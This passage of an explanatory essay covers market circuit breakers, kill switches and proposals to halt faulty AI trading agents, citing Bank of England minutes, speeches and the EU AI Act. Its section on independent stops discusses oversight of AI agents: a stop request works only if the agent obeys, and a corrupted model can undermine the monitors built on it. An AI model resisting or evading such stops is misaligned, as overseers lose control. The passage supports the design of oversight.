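China's regulator said its circuit breaker had caused a "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell before a halt, which makes the halt more likely. Suppose a fund has to sell $1 million of shares. Selling in a hurry will cost it $5,000 in worse prices, but if the market closes first, it expects to lose $30,000 by the next morning. The fund should therefore rush if it thinks the chance of a closure is above one in six. As prices approach the threshold, more sellers decide to rush, and their sales push prices closer to it. But if the halt lasts only 15 minutes and would cost the fund $4,000, the fund has no reason to rush, even if the halt is certain.

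The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam made the theoretical case for a magnet effect in 1994. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which a market-wide circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. In Taiwan, where a share's price could move by at most 7 percent a day, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit. The evidence for the lower limit was weak, which doesn't fit well with a theory about panic selling. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction. This fits the example of the fund, since a seller has little to fear from a brief interruption.

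The effect is hard to measure because a price heading for a limit is usually responding to news, so researchers have to estimate how it would have moved without the limit. The American halts of 2020 are also inconclusive, because three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush during the session.

The evidence therefore supports short halts with widely spaced thresholds better than halts that trap sellers overnight.

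### When stopping does harm

A kill switch stops one firm's programs while the rest of the market keeps trading. It usually cancels the firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. The EU requires every firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel its orders immediately. But a kill switch doesn't remove the positions the programs have already built up. If Knight had used a kill switch after one minute, it would still have had about $150 million of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the average rate.

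A stop can also cause a loss by interrupting two trades meant to offset each other. Suppose a program buys $3 million of shares and is about to sell $3 million of futures to protect the firm against a fall in prices. If the kill switch halts the program between the two trades, a 2 percent fall costs the firm $60,000, even though neither trade was a mistake.

Some systems cannot be stopped safely. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities. Some of them worried that shutting off one faulty system with a kill switch could also impede payments across the financial system.

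A system like that needs a replacement before anyone can safely stop it. In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme. She was discussing cyberattacks, but a kill switch would also leave a firm without a system it relies on.

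The cost of a false trigger determines how sensitive a stop should be. If a firm has a $10 million error once every five years, a stop that prevents nearly all of the loss is worth about $2 million a year. If each false trigger costs $50,000, the stop can go off by mistake 40 times a year before it costs more than it saves. If each costs $5 million, as it might in a payment system, the limit is two false triggers in five years.

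A firm can often avoid a complete stop. If a trading program is faulty, the firm could let a replacement program or a person place only orders that reduce its positions. It could also revoke an AI agent's permission to change files but still let the agent read them.

### Why the stop must be independent

A stop that depends on the system it is supposed to stop may fail along with it. For example, both fail if they rely on the same trade count and it is wrong, or if they run on the same computer and it freezes. A system that has the password to its own limits might change them. A message asking an AI agent to stop works only if the agent acts on it.

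Many exchanges offer a stop called cancel on disconnect. If a firm's connection fails, the exchange cancels the firm's waiting orders, whatever the firm's own computers are doing. A firm can stop much of its trading by pulling a cable, but a brief network fault can have the same effect.

Ghanem applies the same reasoning to AI models that check other models. If an attacker has corrupted the model behind a program, every check that uses that model is also suspect, so only an outside stop is reliable. That stop can be a simple automatic rule, but a person has to choose its threshold and be accountable for the choice.

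Ghanem also proposes measuring a checker's independence by comparing how often it misses a program's own errors with how often it misses errors that someone else planted. Suppose it misses 40 percent of the program's own errors but only 10 percent of the planted ones, a ratio of 4. If 5 percent of the program's output is wrong, errors that get past the checker make up 2 percent of the output. If the checker were independent, the figure would be 0.5 percent.

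A stop outside the system is more independent, but it usually has less information about what the system is doing. A rule that counts only orders can't distinguish a fault from a busy day, so it may trigger falsely more often than a check inside the program. A firm also needs to know that its stop works, and Ghanem recommends regular drills that measure how long a halt takes.

### A stop for faulty AI trading models

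In a June 2026 speech, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails that would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She said only that simulations could explore whether such guardrails are needed, whether markets are already resilient enough, and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. CNA went further than she did, reporting that the guardrails were under consideration.

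Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote on 30 September that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first", before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, treated this as a call for a kill switch, but "points of intervention" could also cover a limit on an agent's orders or a decision to withdraw a model after a failed test.

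Bailey did not present testing as a complete solution and thought formal regulation might follow, according to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026). In the same article, specialists in military AI object that the technology is already doing too much harm for governments to wait until they understand it better.

Breeden's speech and Bailey's quoted remarks leave open what would trigger a market-wide stop, who would control it, which trades it would cover and how trading would restart. The trigger may be the hardest part, because a stop for faulty AI models requires someone to establish within minutes that the models are to blame, whereas an ordinary circuit breaker needs only a price. After the 2010 flash crash, regulators took almost five months to publish their findings.

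Stopping only the AI agents could make a crash worse. Suppose investors want to sell 100 million shares and buy 80 million, a gap of 20 million. If agents account for 40 million of the sales and 30 million of the purchases, stopping them halves the gap to 10 million. But if they account for 40 million of the sales and 50 million of the purchases, stopping them widens it to 30 million. Before acting, officials would need to know whether the agents were selling more than they were buying.

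Stopping everyone avoids this problem, but it requires authority over every place where people can trade, and no exchange had that in the 2016 sterling crash. Agents outside finance present the same difficulty. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents run by one organisation, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents on the open internet. An organisation can stop all the agents it runs, but in a shared system it can stop only its own, and on the open internet no central authority can stop them all.

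At the June meeting of the Bank of England's consortium, according to the Bank's minutes, one group of members proposed that firms prepare their response to failures beforehand: identify the type of failure, find the signals that reveal it, decide how much evidence they need to diagnose it, and then apply controls they have already chosen. Another group wanted supervisors to ask whether each firm can use agents safely and whether the whole financial system can contain the agents' behaviour. These are the members' views, not the Bank's policy.

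In February, some members also asked whether AI trading poses any risks that older trading programs don't. If it mostly causes familiar price crashes, a circuit breaker that responds to prices will cover many of them without anyone having to identify the model at fault. A separate AI stop would be more useful for errors that don't move prices much at first, such as thousands of agents making the same wrong payment.

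Under the EU's AI Act, a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, but the EU has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that many agents may not count as high-risk. They also argue that the Act treats an AI system as a product with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, which poorly describes an agent that acts and adapts over long periods. In their view, occasional oversight doesn't equip regulators to step in when an agent goes wrong.

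If they are right, a kill switch and a rollback may not be enough for an agent, because its actions can keep having effects after it stops, as with the cancelled order in the headphone shop.
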